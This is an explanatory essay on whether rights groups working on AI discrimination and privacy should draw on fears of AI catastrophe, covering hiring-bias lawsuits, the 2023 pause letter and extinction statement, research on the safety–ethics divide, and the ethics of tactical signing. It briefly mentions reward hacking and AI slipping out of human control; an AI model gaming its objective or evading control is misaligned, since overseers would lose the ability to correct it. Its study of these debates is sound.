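# Using fears of AI catastrophe to win support for rules on discrimination and privacy

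## Two groups that want AI regulated, and the proposal to join their causes

Most of the organised pressure to regulate artificial intelligence comes from two kinds of group. Rights groups (civil-rights, privacy, digital-rights and AI-ethics organisations) want the law to deal with present harms, the injuries that AI systems already cause, chiefly discrimination and violations of privacy. Safety groups are organisations and researchers whose main concern is catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future.

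The two groups have often been at odds, but some people who want rules on discrimination and privacy have proposed drawing on the fear of catastrophe to get those rules. This proposal, referred to here as the linking strategy, covers several ideas that rest on quite different assumptions about how people and legislatures behave.

### An age cut-off and a pathogen

A woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, a company that hired people to teach English to students in China. Its software rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent in the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, sued the company in 2022. According to K-12 Dive, a trade publication on schools, the agency claimed that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged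 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that it had turned away more than 200 people. The company denied the allegations and paid $365,000 to settle. Under a consent decree of September 2023, the company may not ask applicants for a date of birth before offering them a job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*.

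Lawyers use the term algorithmic discrimination for unlawful or unjustified worse treatment of a protected group that results from an automated system. The tutor's case is unusually simple because, if the EEOC was right, somebody typed in a number. The suit against Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to handle applications, is less simple. After three years of litigation, the parties still disagree about whether the software was used to assess any applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined an age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability that could take in millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the age group and refuse the classes. It argues that it is only a vendor, that each customer switches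 on and configures the features in dispute, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people suing.

There is no court case over the catastrophic harm that safety groups fear. Someone who wants to release a dangerous pathogen may lack the training to grow it, keep it stable or spread it, and that lack of skill helps protect everyone else. Safety groups fear that a capable general-purpose model could supply the skill by answering questions that textbooks leave open and helping the user work out why an attempt failed. Such an attack might happen once or never, but if it did happen, it could kill people who had never heard of the model or the company that built it.

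A legislator who wanted to prevent both would need different tools for each. Age discrimination in hiring has been illegal in the United States since 1967, so the tutor mostly needed a way to find out what had happened to her. She found out only because she thought of changing her birth date. Rules to help her would fall largely on the deployer, the business or public body that uses an AI system, and would require it to tell applicants that software is screening them, check the results for bias and explain rejections. Rules to prevent the pathogen scenario have to apply to the developer before it releases the model, because a lawsuit after a pandemic would do little good. They would require the developer to test the model, secure it and report problems. A frontier law is one that places duties on developers of the most capable models, mainly to limit catastrophic risk.

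### Where the two groups came from

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety side to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people and what could go wrong if their goals differed from ours. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers turned these abstract worries into a technical agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It included problems such as reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has heavily influenced the field, and its adherents often treat preventing extinction as a moral priority.

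AI ethics grew out of research on biased data and unfair decisions, and it draws on critical theory and the social study of science. Its researchers tend to see a discriminatory system as the product of an unequal society and of the firms that built and bought it, whereas a safety researcher would look first for a badly specified objective. The campaigning side is broader than the academic field. In March 2024, organisations wrote to the US Secretary of Commerce to insist that work on AI's theoretical risks begin with the harm AI does now. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the AI Now Institute and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation (Data & Society, *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now*, 2024).

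*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the disagreement between safety and ethics researchers to how likely they think it is that people will build autonomous systems they cannot control. Safety researchers generally expect this to become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This affects how urgent each group considers the matter, what regulation it thinks is proportionate, and whether it believes the other side is arguing in good faith. The groups also have different values, and would still disagree about priorities if they agreed on the odds. Safety research leans utilitarian and counts future generations, while ethics research gives priority to people who already carry most of the burdens.

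Bristow and colleagues warn that the two camps are partly stereotypes, since they overlap and each has internal disagreements. The labels can also mislead, because someone the police stop because of a biased system could fairly call that a safety problem.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

The quarrel was already some years old when the wider public noticed it. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, now more than 31,000, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us. They also wanted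 new regulators, audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm that AI causes. The first work cited in the letter's first footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper. Within days, they replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few hands. They asked for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and be accountable for their products' output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told reporters that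 ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Gebru and colleagues were a little unfair to say that the letter addressed "none" of the harms they listed. Their list included synthetic media, and the letter's first question was about propaganda. Their complaint holds up better on the subjects that matter most to rights groups, since the words "discrimination" and "privacy" do not appear in the letter.

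A much shorter statement followed two months later. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The notable signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The executives' signatures were a problem for rights groups, which wanted their companies regulated. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, dismissed the statement as "self-serving hype" and argued that it distracts the public and regulators from concrete harms.

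The Center for AI Safety had written in the same press release that it was crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. But the 22-word statement itself included none of this.

A few weeks later, members of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting on AI ethics, replied with their own statement. They told policymakers that the tools to design, audit or resist AI systems already existed and that it was time to use them. The best-known signatory named in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* was Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. A researcher from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also signed, which is some evidence for Bristow and colleagues'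 point about overlap.

### Two literatures that rarely meet

Published research is a better guide than open letters to ordinary working relations between the two groups, because open letters tend to show disputes at their angriest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. About half came from FAccT and the other large AI-ethics conference, and half from an existing collection of safety papers, which they extended with the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

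They could not find the full text of 19 papers. A language model read the rest and scored each from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, and the combination of the two scores puts a paper in one of four modes.

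| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

95.4 percent of the papers do not engage with the other field. Coexistence papers present both kinds of concern without arguing over them. Confrontation papers try to discredit the other side, and ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to do this, which fits the pattern of 2023. Bridging papers combine real argument with a search for common problems, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more of them.

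The headline figure probably overstates the hostility, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension, but a paper can also score low because the other side's concerns are irrelevant to its topic. An engineer who studies why image classifiers fail in fog has no particular reason to mention hiring bias. The marks are also less reliable than their decimals suggest. As a check, the pair scored 272 papers themselves, and their agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Where they differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own marks if persuaded. That raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the check was no longer independent.

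Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords to label the papers and their authors as safety or ethics, then mapped co-authorships among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1 percent were between authors with the same label. They also found that 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random.

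The gap is real but not enormous. Roytburg and Miller put more emphasis on their finding that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest routes between the camps, so that contact depends on a handful of people. But the figure is 52.9 percent in the shuffled network, so most of the concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. Also, 51 percent of the repeat authors in their data count as "mixed", with keywords from both fields in their work, which is hard to reconcile with two sealed communities.

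A larger limit of both studies, for anyone interested in legislation, is that they examine papers rather than campaigns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave out lobbying, private funding and the social differences between the two communities, and say that these may be the main drivers of the confrontation. They also warn that a collection of formal papers may miss quick shifts of opinion on social media. Two organisations can back the same bill without publishing together, or cite each other for years while disagreeing about legislation. A co-authorship network would also miss political cooperation such as the joint letter that the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group, published in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter. It called for three US policies to address present harms and emerging threats together.

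### Four ways a link could work

The linking strategy is to use concern about catastrophic risk to gain support for rules against present harms. That concern is widespread. The Center for AI Safety cited a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. It is less obvious how this concern might help a rejected job applicant, but there are at least four possible mechanisms.

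Attention to one AI risk might spread to others. A senator who first takes an interest in AI because of pandemics may hold hearings, hire staff who understand the technology, and then hear from people whom hiring software has rejected. But attention to one problem could just as easily reduce the attention or resources given to another, because a committee has limited time and a foundation has limited money. Baker had this effect, called crowding out, in mind.

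Advocates could also borrow the language of catastrophe by describing the tutor's rejection as an early case of humans losing control over machines that decide their lives. This framing would draw attention to the machine and away from the employer who allegedly chose the cut-off. Gebru and colleagues object to that shift, writing that accountability lies with the builders of a system and not with the artefact.

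The third possibility requires no persuasion. A law that obliges developers to let outsiders audit their models, or to report serious incidents, might serve both aims whatever its supporters had in mind. Whether it does depends on how the law is written. An auditor who tests only for knowledge of pathogens will learn nothing about age bias, and a duty on developers may not apply to the employer who sets the filter.

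Finally, the two groups could put their rules into a single bill or lobby together against a common threat, while each keeps its own rules and reasons. In the United States, the obvious threat is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. One act of Congress could wipe out both a state's rules on automated hiring and its frontier AI law, so rights groups and safety groups could oppose it together even if they agree on little else.

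These mechanisms can succeed or fail separately. If a survey found that warnings of extinction leave people just as worried about bias as before, that would be evidence against crowding out in public opinion, but it wouldn't show whether an audit rule covers both harms. Organisations that think each other's priorities are absurd could still hold a coalition together for one vote.

Safety groups can also use present harms to win support for rules on catastrophic risk. Many voters who cannot picture a runaway AI have had an automated system turn them down for something. The pause letter arguably did this to a small degree, since its questions began with propaganda and jobs and its first footnote cited a paper on present harms. In either direction, people may invoke the other side's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities, a danger Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note when they discuss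 coexistence. The reply from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors suggests how the other side may react.

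## The case for joining the causes

The fullest written arguments for a common campaign come mostly from people who study catastrophic risk. That is a little odd, since the linking strategy should mainly benefit people who work on discrimination and privacy, and it affects what the arguments offer each side. None of these writers sets out the whole case in one place, but one can assemble it from several of them:

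1. Many people, including politicians, who have never thought about hiring software worry about AI catastrophe, and that worry makes them willing to regulate AI companies.
2. Discrimination, privacy violations and catastrophe have a common cause in companies that release powerful systems without outside control.
3. Some rules would therefore reduce both kinds of danger.
4. People can support such a rule for different reasons, without first settling which danger matters more.
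5. Legislators listen more to a united group of experts than to two groups that quarrel.

The conclusion is that rights groups should use concern about catastrophe to win the rules they want, and should campaign with safety groups wherever both want the same rule. People clearly do vote for the same bill for different reasons. The claims about a common cause and shared rules are weaker, and most of the argument depends on them.

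### Which cause needs the other's popularity

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, was early to argue for reconciling the two sides. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Baum (2016) argued that people did not have to choose between long-term and short-term threats from AI, because some actions would address both. Baum (2018) developed this argument in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", and thinks they are opposing the wrong people. Both camps include researchers who build AI because it is interesting and who regard its consequences as somebody else's job. Baum would rather see everyone who cares about the consequences united against that attitude. Someone who worries about biased sentencing software and someone who worries about superintelligence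 would then be allies, and each would gain whenever the other persuaded a researcher or an official that AI's effects on society matter.

Baum expects the gains to come through research culture, technical work and policy. AI researchers are easier to interest in discrimination or the safety of self-driving cars than in superintelligence, because those problems already exist. Once researchers are used to asking about consequences, some of them will start to think about future generations, and the habit may last until systems that are speculative today are in ordinary use. On the technical side, he cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes problems that arise in both present and future systems. In policy, lawyers who learn how AI works to deal with present harms will be better prepared for later ones, and governments will hire technical staff who can work on both.

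Nearly all of these benefits go to work on long-term risk rather than to rights groups. Present harms attract recruits, some of whom then move on to long-term risk. Baum advises emphasising near-term AI because researchers and policymakers find it more interesting. If he was right, rights groups had little support to gain from joining the causes, since theirs was already the more popular one.

In return, Baum mostly offers them solidarity. At the end of the paper, he rewrites a passage from a 2016 *New York Times* article by Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of AI. Crawford had called fear of superintelligence a distraction from discrimination. In Baum's version, the distraction is enthusiasm for AI as an intellectual triumph. He lists inequality and discrimination first among the problems this enthusiasm hides, and a possible threat to humanity last.

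*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) describes a similarly uneven exchange. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh was then executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper argues that privacy and algorithmic bias are connected with the risks of superhuman AI. It says people who care about the long term should take an interest in present problems, because the policies, collaborations and research developed now could affect what happens later. In return, people who work on present problems could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. That may be useful to a regulator, but the linking strategy needs votes or public pressure.

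The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* draws a stronger connection. Biased algorithms, job losses and the growing power of technology companies could together entrench discrimination and lock in far more extreme global inequality than exists today. If so, discrimination is also a long-term problem, and safety researchers have reason to fight it.

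Baum acknowledges that not every safety researcher will agree. Someone who ranks problems by their effect on all future generations may conclude that racial bias in sentencing matters little beside a machine that could end civilisation. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality leads some people to oppose racial bias and others to set it aside because future people vastly outnumber present ones. A rights group should expect such an ally's support to last only as long as its cause appears to have large effects on the distant future.

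By 2023, extinction was in the headlines, and one could argue that AI safety was now popular enough to help win support for rules on discrimination and privacy. Survey experiments can partly test whether it was, but either cause can help the other, depending on which danger a particular audience finds more alarming at the time.

### One culprit, several remedies

Gideon Futerman, who came to the subject from research on solar geoengineering, made the version of the argument that the linking strategy requires. In March 2023, a few days before the pause letter, he posted *We are fighting a shared battle* (Deogin, 2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Deogin. The essay was meant to make the scientific dispute between the camps politically irrelevant.

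If language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together without understanding them, then AI companies are using talk of superhuman intelligence to win money and influence while their flawed products hurt people. If the models are instead close to superintelligence, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. Either way, a handful of firms, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind in Futerman's account, make decisions for the rest of humanity without its consent. Both camps should therefore want to slow or stop the research, reduce the hype, and get the public and governments to scrutinize the companies more closely.

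Futerman thinks each camp has something the other lacks. Ethics researchers have been better at exposing hype, and safety researchers may even have sped up AI development. But the urgency of existential harm seems to resonate with the public, and Futerman suggests that such feelings could be "very useful tools if utilised to fight the companies rather than empower them". That condition matters because a warning that a product might end the world can also advertise the product.

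Many rights groups would agree with this diagnosis. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a joint statement that rights groups issued in 2021, says that AI systems worsen "structural imbalances of power" and that the harm often falls on the most marginalised people.

The culprit is less clearly the same in the cases that rights groups bring. The company in the English tutor's case sold language lessons, and its software could have rejected her even if OpenAI and DeepMind had never existed, since any programmer could have typed in the alleged age limit decades ago. The parties in the Workday litigation dispute how responsibility divides between a software vendor and the employers that configure its product. Futerman's culprits play a larger part when an employer screens applicants with a tool built on one of their models, since a bias in the model may carry over into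 the tool.

Even when the same company causes two harms, that does not mean the same remedy will fix both. A chemical company might poison a river and also pay its female employees less than its male ones. Its power over the town may explain why it gets away with both, but a pollution permit will not raise the women's wages. To choose a remedy, a legislator has to know how the harm comes about, and biased hiring and dangerous biological advice come about in different ways.

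The inference works better for rules that target company power itself. Futerman's list includes competition law, liability for harmful output, copyright suits and controls on computing power. Liability would put pressure on companies whichever harm people fear most, although how far a rule covers both kinds of harm depends on its wording.

The two camps could disagree even here, over competition law. Breaking up a dominant firm appeals to anyone who objects to concentrated power, but people who fear a loss of control over AI often blame rivalry between firms for the lack of caution. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, quote Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who signed the pause letter, as saying that "this is all happening because of competition". If he is right, replacing one large laboratory with four could leave each with less time for safety tests.

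A reader raised another difficulty in the comments under Futerman's essay. If superintelligence is not a real danger, the remaining harms of AI are smaller, and we have to weigh them against its benefits. Wind farms kill some wildlife, but most people still think we should build them. Futerman replied that the essay was for people who already believe the current path is too dangerous. That is a fair answer, but it leaves out many of the people a coalition would need to persuade, and perhaps some rights groups. An organisation that wants employers to audit and explain their hiring software has no obvious need for a halt to research on general intelligence, and could lose support among legislators by asking for one.

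### Agreement without shared reasons

Futerman wants a broad political alliance. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose something narrower, an idea from constitutional law that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. In such an agreement, people support the same policy for different reasons. Stix and Maas say it suits cases where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is too urgent to wait. They mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

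One example concerns tools that let companies or governments watch people and secretly steer what they believe. A privacy campaigner wants limits on these tools because of the surveillance that already happens. A safety researcher may fear that a future government will use AI to make its values permanent. Both can vote for the same limits without convincing each other. If they first had to agree on how likely a permanent dictatorship was, they might never vote on the limits at all.

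Stix and Maas also suggest agreements on military AI, disinformation and publishing research that criminals could misuse. They want policies that promote privacy-preserving AI, but they offer less on discrimination. They suggest that both camps could study whether publicly naming a biased product gets its maker to fix it, though none of their four policy areas would give a rejected job applicant much help. They did not mean the list to be complete, but they were looking for common ground and found more of it in surveillance than in hiring.

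Stix and Maas use three cases from the history of technology to show the benefits of unity. In 2003, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley quarrelled publicly about what nanotechnology could ever do. Their quarrel reduced the field's debate to a caricature, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to shape policy as a result. Biologists did better with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, California, in 1975, set shared safety standards and helped to start an informed public discussion. In the 1950s and 1960s, a network of natural and social scientists opposed anti-ballistic missile systems. Its members kept to a few concrete policy goals, argued their case to American officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems.

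These cases give some support to the idea that experts have more influence when they agree, though three selected examples are limited evidence, and the missile treaty also needed two governments that wanted one. They are weaker evidence for agreement between people with different reasons. The biologists at Asilomar belonged largely to one field and were worried about the same experiments. They did not have to overcome a dispute about whether the main danger was real, as safety and ethics researchers do. The Universal Declaration is a closer parallel, but Stix and Maas mention it only in passing. They also acknowledge that they assume, and do not prove, that a united front has more influence on policy.

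They credit well-publicised cases of discrimination, secrecy and surveillance with driving changes in AI policy, and cite the campaign against a biased algorithm for British visa applications and a law on AI in video job interviews. This is awkward for the linking strategy, because the present harms in those cases attracted attention without appeals to fears of AI catastrophe.

Stix and Maas discuss the limits of their proposal. Because the parties have not examined why they agree, they do not know how far their agreement extends. For example, two groups may campaign together for independent audits and discover only when drafting the rules that they want auditors to test for different things. A quick agreement on one policy may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. Proposing such an agreement also assumes that AI policy is urgent, which some people would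 dispute.

The most important practical limit is vagueness. Groups that cannot agree on a rule may settle for a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Stix and Maas call this the worst of both worlds, because the parties have stopped discussing their differences and still have no policy. They recommend tying every agreement to a specific and practicable measure. Baum's paper shows why this advice is needed. He suggests that lawmakers could cope with rapid technical change by using general wording, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", but every company the two camps wanted to regulate could agree to that wording as easily as they could.

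### A signature in Brussels

Joining the causes had an early practical test on 30 November 2021, when European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and 119 other organisations published a joint statement on the European Union's proposed AI Act. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter, and a Spanish Roma foundation.

According to EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), the signatories wanted bans on social scoring, emotion recognition, predictions of future crime and the remote biometric identification of people in public places. They also wanted deployers of high-risk systems to publish an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. People affected by a decision would have a right to an explanation and could go to court. The demands did not concern extinction or pandemics.

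Two months later, Brakel and Uuk, the institute's two staff members for EU policy, answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AMA*. They said their priorities in Europe were the regulation of autonomous weapons and the risk, including existential risk, from increasingly powerful AI. When a reader asked whether people working on bias and fairness wanted to collaborate, Brakel and Uuk pointed to their support for the EDRi statement. They said many of the people they dealt with in Brussels knew little about long-term risks but had generally been receptive.

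This was close to what Stix and Maas had in mind. EDRi added a footnote calling the text a "baseline agreement" and explaining that some signatories had more specific or extensive positions. The institute could support a ban on emotion recognition without having to persuade a refugee organisation to worry about superintelligence.

Brakel and Uuk also gave a better reason for cooperation than a shared dislike of large companies. A bias in a general-purpose model may do no harm until other firms build products on the model, and then appear in many products at once. Someone who cares only about discrimination therefore has a reason to want duties on the model's developer as well as on the employer who uses the product. Futerman's argument about company power lacks this kind of account of how the harm spreads.

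However, the episode is weak evidence for the linking strategy. A safety group added its name to a rights campaign, but nobody used the fear of catastrophe to win anything. The institute risked little as one of 120 signatories, and its signature probably changed few minds. The signature also did not commit the institute for long, since the pause letter sixteen months later mentioned neither discrimination nor privacy.

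### Kamala Harris and the word "existential"

The best-known attempt to borrow the language of catastrophe came from Kamala Harris, then vice president of the United States. She spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the British government's summit on AI safety. The official transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), opens with the usual meaning of "existential threats". Harris said the term is often applied to AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She called these threats profound and said they demanded global action.

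She then turned to threats that were already causing harm and that, "to many people, also feel existential". If an older man loses his health insurance because of an algorithm's mistake, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, about the family of a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and about democracy amid a flood of AI-made misinformation.

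Harris says in the introduction that these harms "feel" existential, but in her questions she apparently treats them as existential in fact. The stronger claim may be literally true for the man without health cover, since people die for lack of treatment. But the scale has changed, from humanity's survival in discussions of existential risk to one man's survival in Harris's question.

She changed the meaning openly. Her audience had heard the standard meaning a minute earlier and could judge whether the comparison was fair. She also did not play down the larger danger to make room for the smaller ones, so the speech is a fairly clear example of linking them by someone who said she took both seriously.

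Harris used the comparison to support her proposal that AI safety should mean addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals and communities. In the same speech she announced the creation of the United States AI Safety Institute. The institute's spending will depend on how "safety" is defined, and a definition that covers the man harmed by the faulty algorithm gives people like him a claim on the budget.

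There is no way to tell from the speech whether borrowing the word "existential" persuaded anyone. Harris also announced that ten philanthropies had initially committed $200 million to work that included preventing discrimination, but they had done so before she asked her questions. The method is also difficult for many rights groups to use. "Existential" sounds grave in these debates largely because people take warnings of extinction seriously. An organisation that has spent years calling those warnings hype can hardly rely on them to make a lost insurance policy sound more urgent.

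### What a doubter can honestly say

Some people who link the two dangers believe in both. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that malicious users of AI might do anything from committing fraud to producing toxic agents that kill large numbers of people. If he asks for oversight of large models on both grounds, he is not misleading anyone, though he may be mistaken about one danger. Others link the dangers tactically, invoking one they doubt because their audience fears it.

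Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, found several people of this second sort among the letter's early supporters. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the letter's famous names could give it public impact. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, considered it the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators.

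This was a course paper with a small sample of people who chose to reply, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such motives were among the letter's tens of thousands of signatories. It also offers little evidence about discrimination and privacy in particular, since the interviewees worried mostly about misinformation, jobs, fraud and the concentration of power. But it does establish that some experts signed a warning about catastrophe to draw attention to something else.

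Rosman defended the practice, saying that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that people sign if the overall sentiment is right. That is reasonable when a petition makes many claims and the signatory accepts the main ones, but it is harder to defend when the signatory doubts the central warning. An expert's signature is valuable because readers treat it as testimony from someone who knows the field. Many readers would have given Vardi's name less weight if they had known he rejected nearly every line, which is good evidence that the signature alone misled them.

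However, people can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe without ruling it out. James Koppel, a signatory whose main worry is existential risk, argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humankind would be reason enough not to develop more powerful systems. A rights campaigner who thinks the chance is about 1 percent can honestly say so and ask for precautions, but it would be dishonest to talk as if the chance were 50 percent because a legislator seems frightened.

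A campaigner who thinks the chance of catastrophe is practically zero can still support a bill for her own reasons and leave that subject to others, which is all that an incompletely theorized agreement requires. She cannot honestly warn of extinction herself to get a rule on job applications, but she can address other people's fears without claiming to share them. For example, she can tell a senator that the inspectors he wants for dangerous models could also check hiring software, if that is true of the bill. Before signing a joint letter, she can ask for a footnote like EDRi's, so that readers know which claims the signatories share.

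Apart from the ethics, the deception could easily backfire. In 2023, critics accused AI executives of self-serving hype for signing a warning about extinction, and companies would gladly make the same accusation against a rights group whose private doubts became public. Arguing from extinction also affects what ends up in the law. A senator won over by the threat of extinction will judge each clause by whether it makes extinction less likely. A duty on employers to check their hiring software for age bias will look irrelevant to him, and he may give it up early when the sponsors need votes.

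## The case that talk of catastrophe damages work on present harms

Many rights groups think that linking their work to fears of AI catastrophe would hurt their cause. The fullest statement of their objection comes from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, and that work on present accountability and long-term safety could inform each other in theory. But they think that in practice "one framework is designed to override the other", because many people who work on long-term risk always rank extinction first.

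That is one of four claims that critics of catastrophe talk tend to combine, though someone could accept any one and reject the rest. The second is that attention and money are limited, so concern about catastrophe takes a share that would otherwise go to present harms. The third is that warnings of catastrophe flatter AI companies and help them avoid responsibility for what their products do now. The fourth is that such warnings give authority to technical and security experts at the expense of everyone else.

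### A legislature's limited time

Three Montreal academics and a Google vice president made the argument about attention in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023). They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what matters. They compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike. An asteroid could be a disaster for our species, but governments spend little on deflecting one because a strike is unlikely and the money would have to come from more pressing work such as clean energy.

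They also argue that giving priority to existential risk may make it harder to deal with known harms, but that the reverse is not true. Limited attention cannot explain this asymmetry on its own, since an hour a committee spends on hiring software is also an hour it does not spend on pandemics. The argument also depends on the premise that work on today's flawed systems makes future ones safer, while rules for a future superintelligence do little for anybody now and may get in the way. Their best example is a limit on the open release of AI models. Such a limit makes sense to someone who fears an AI that spreads across networks beyond human control, but it could hamper efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies.

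Richards and colleagues only briefly discuss using fears of AI catastrophe to win support for rules on discrimination and privacy. They grant that talk of a rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' and the public's attention to AI safety, but they worry that using such an emotive issue may backfire, because they consider the scenario extremely unlikely.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that attention to one kind of risk does not always reduce attention to another. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the reply comes partly from the side being criticised, but their Californian example is fair. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. That is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if talk of catastrophe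 drew attention away from present harms. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone who worries about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which someone who worries about extinction may consider useless.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI catastrophe that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. But view counts don't show whether those readers would otherwise have been reading about present harms such as biased hiring software. Survey experiments are a better test of whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to those harms.

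Money is easier to count than attention, but it raises the same difficulty. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed to AI safety research. Rights groups lost this money only if they might otherwise have received it, and a foundation with those roots might well have spent it on malaria instead. The argument is stronger for public money, because a government that has just paid for one AI institute may not want to pay for another.

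### Counting people who do not exist yet

Limited attention would be less of a problem if people divided it in proportion to the harms. AlgorithmWatch's main argument is that longtermism prevents this. Loi and colleagues define longtermism as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Its supporters often compare options by expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome is by its probability.

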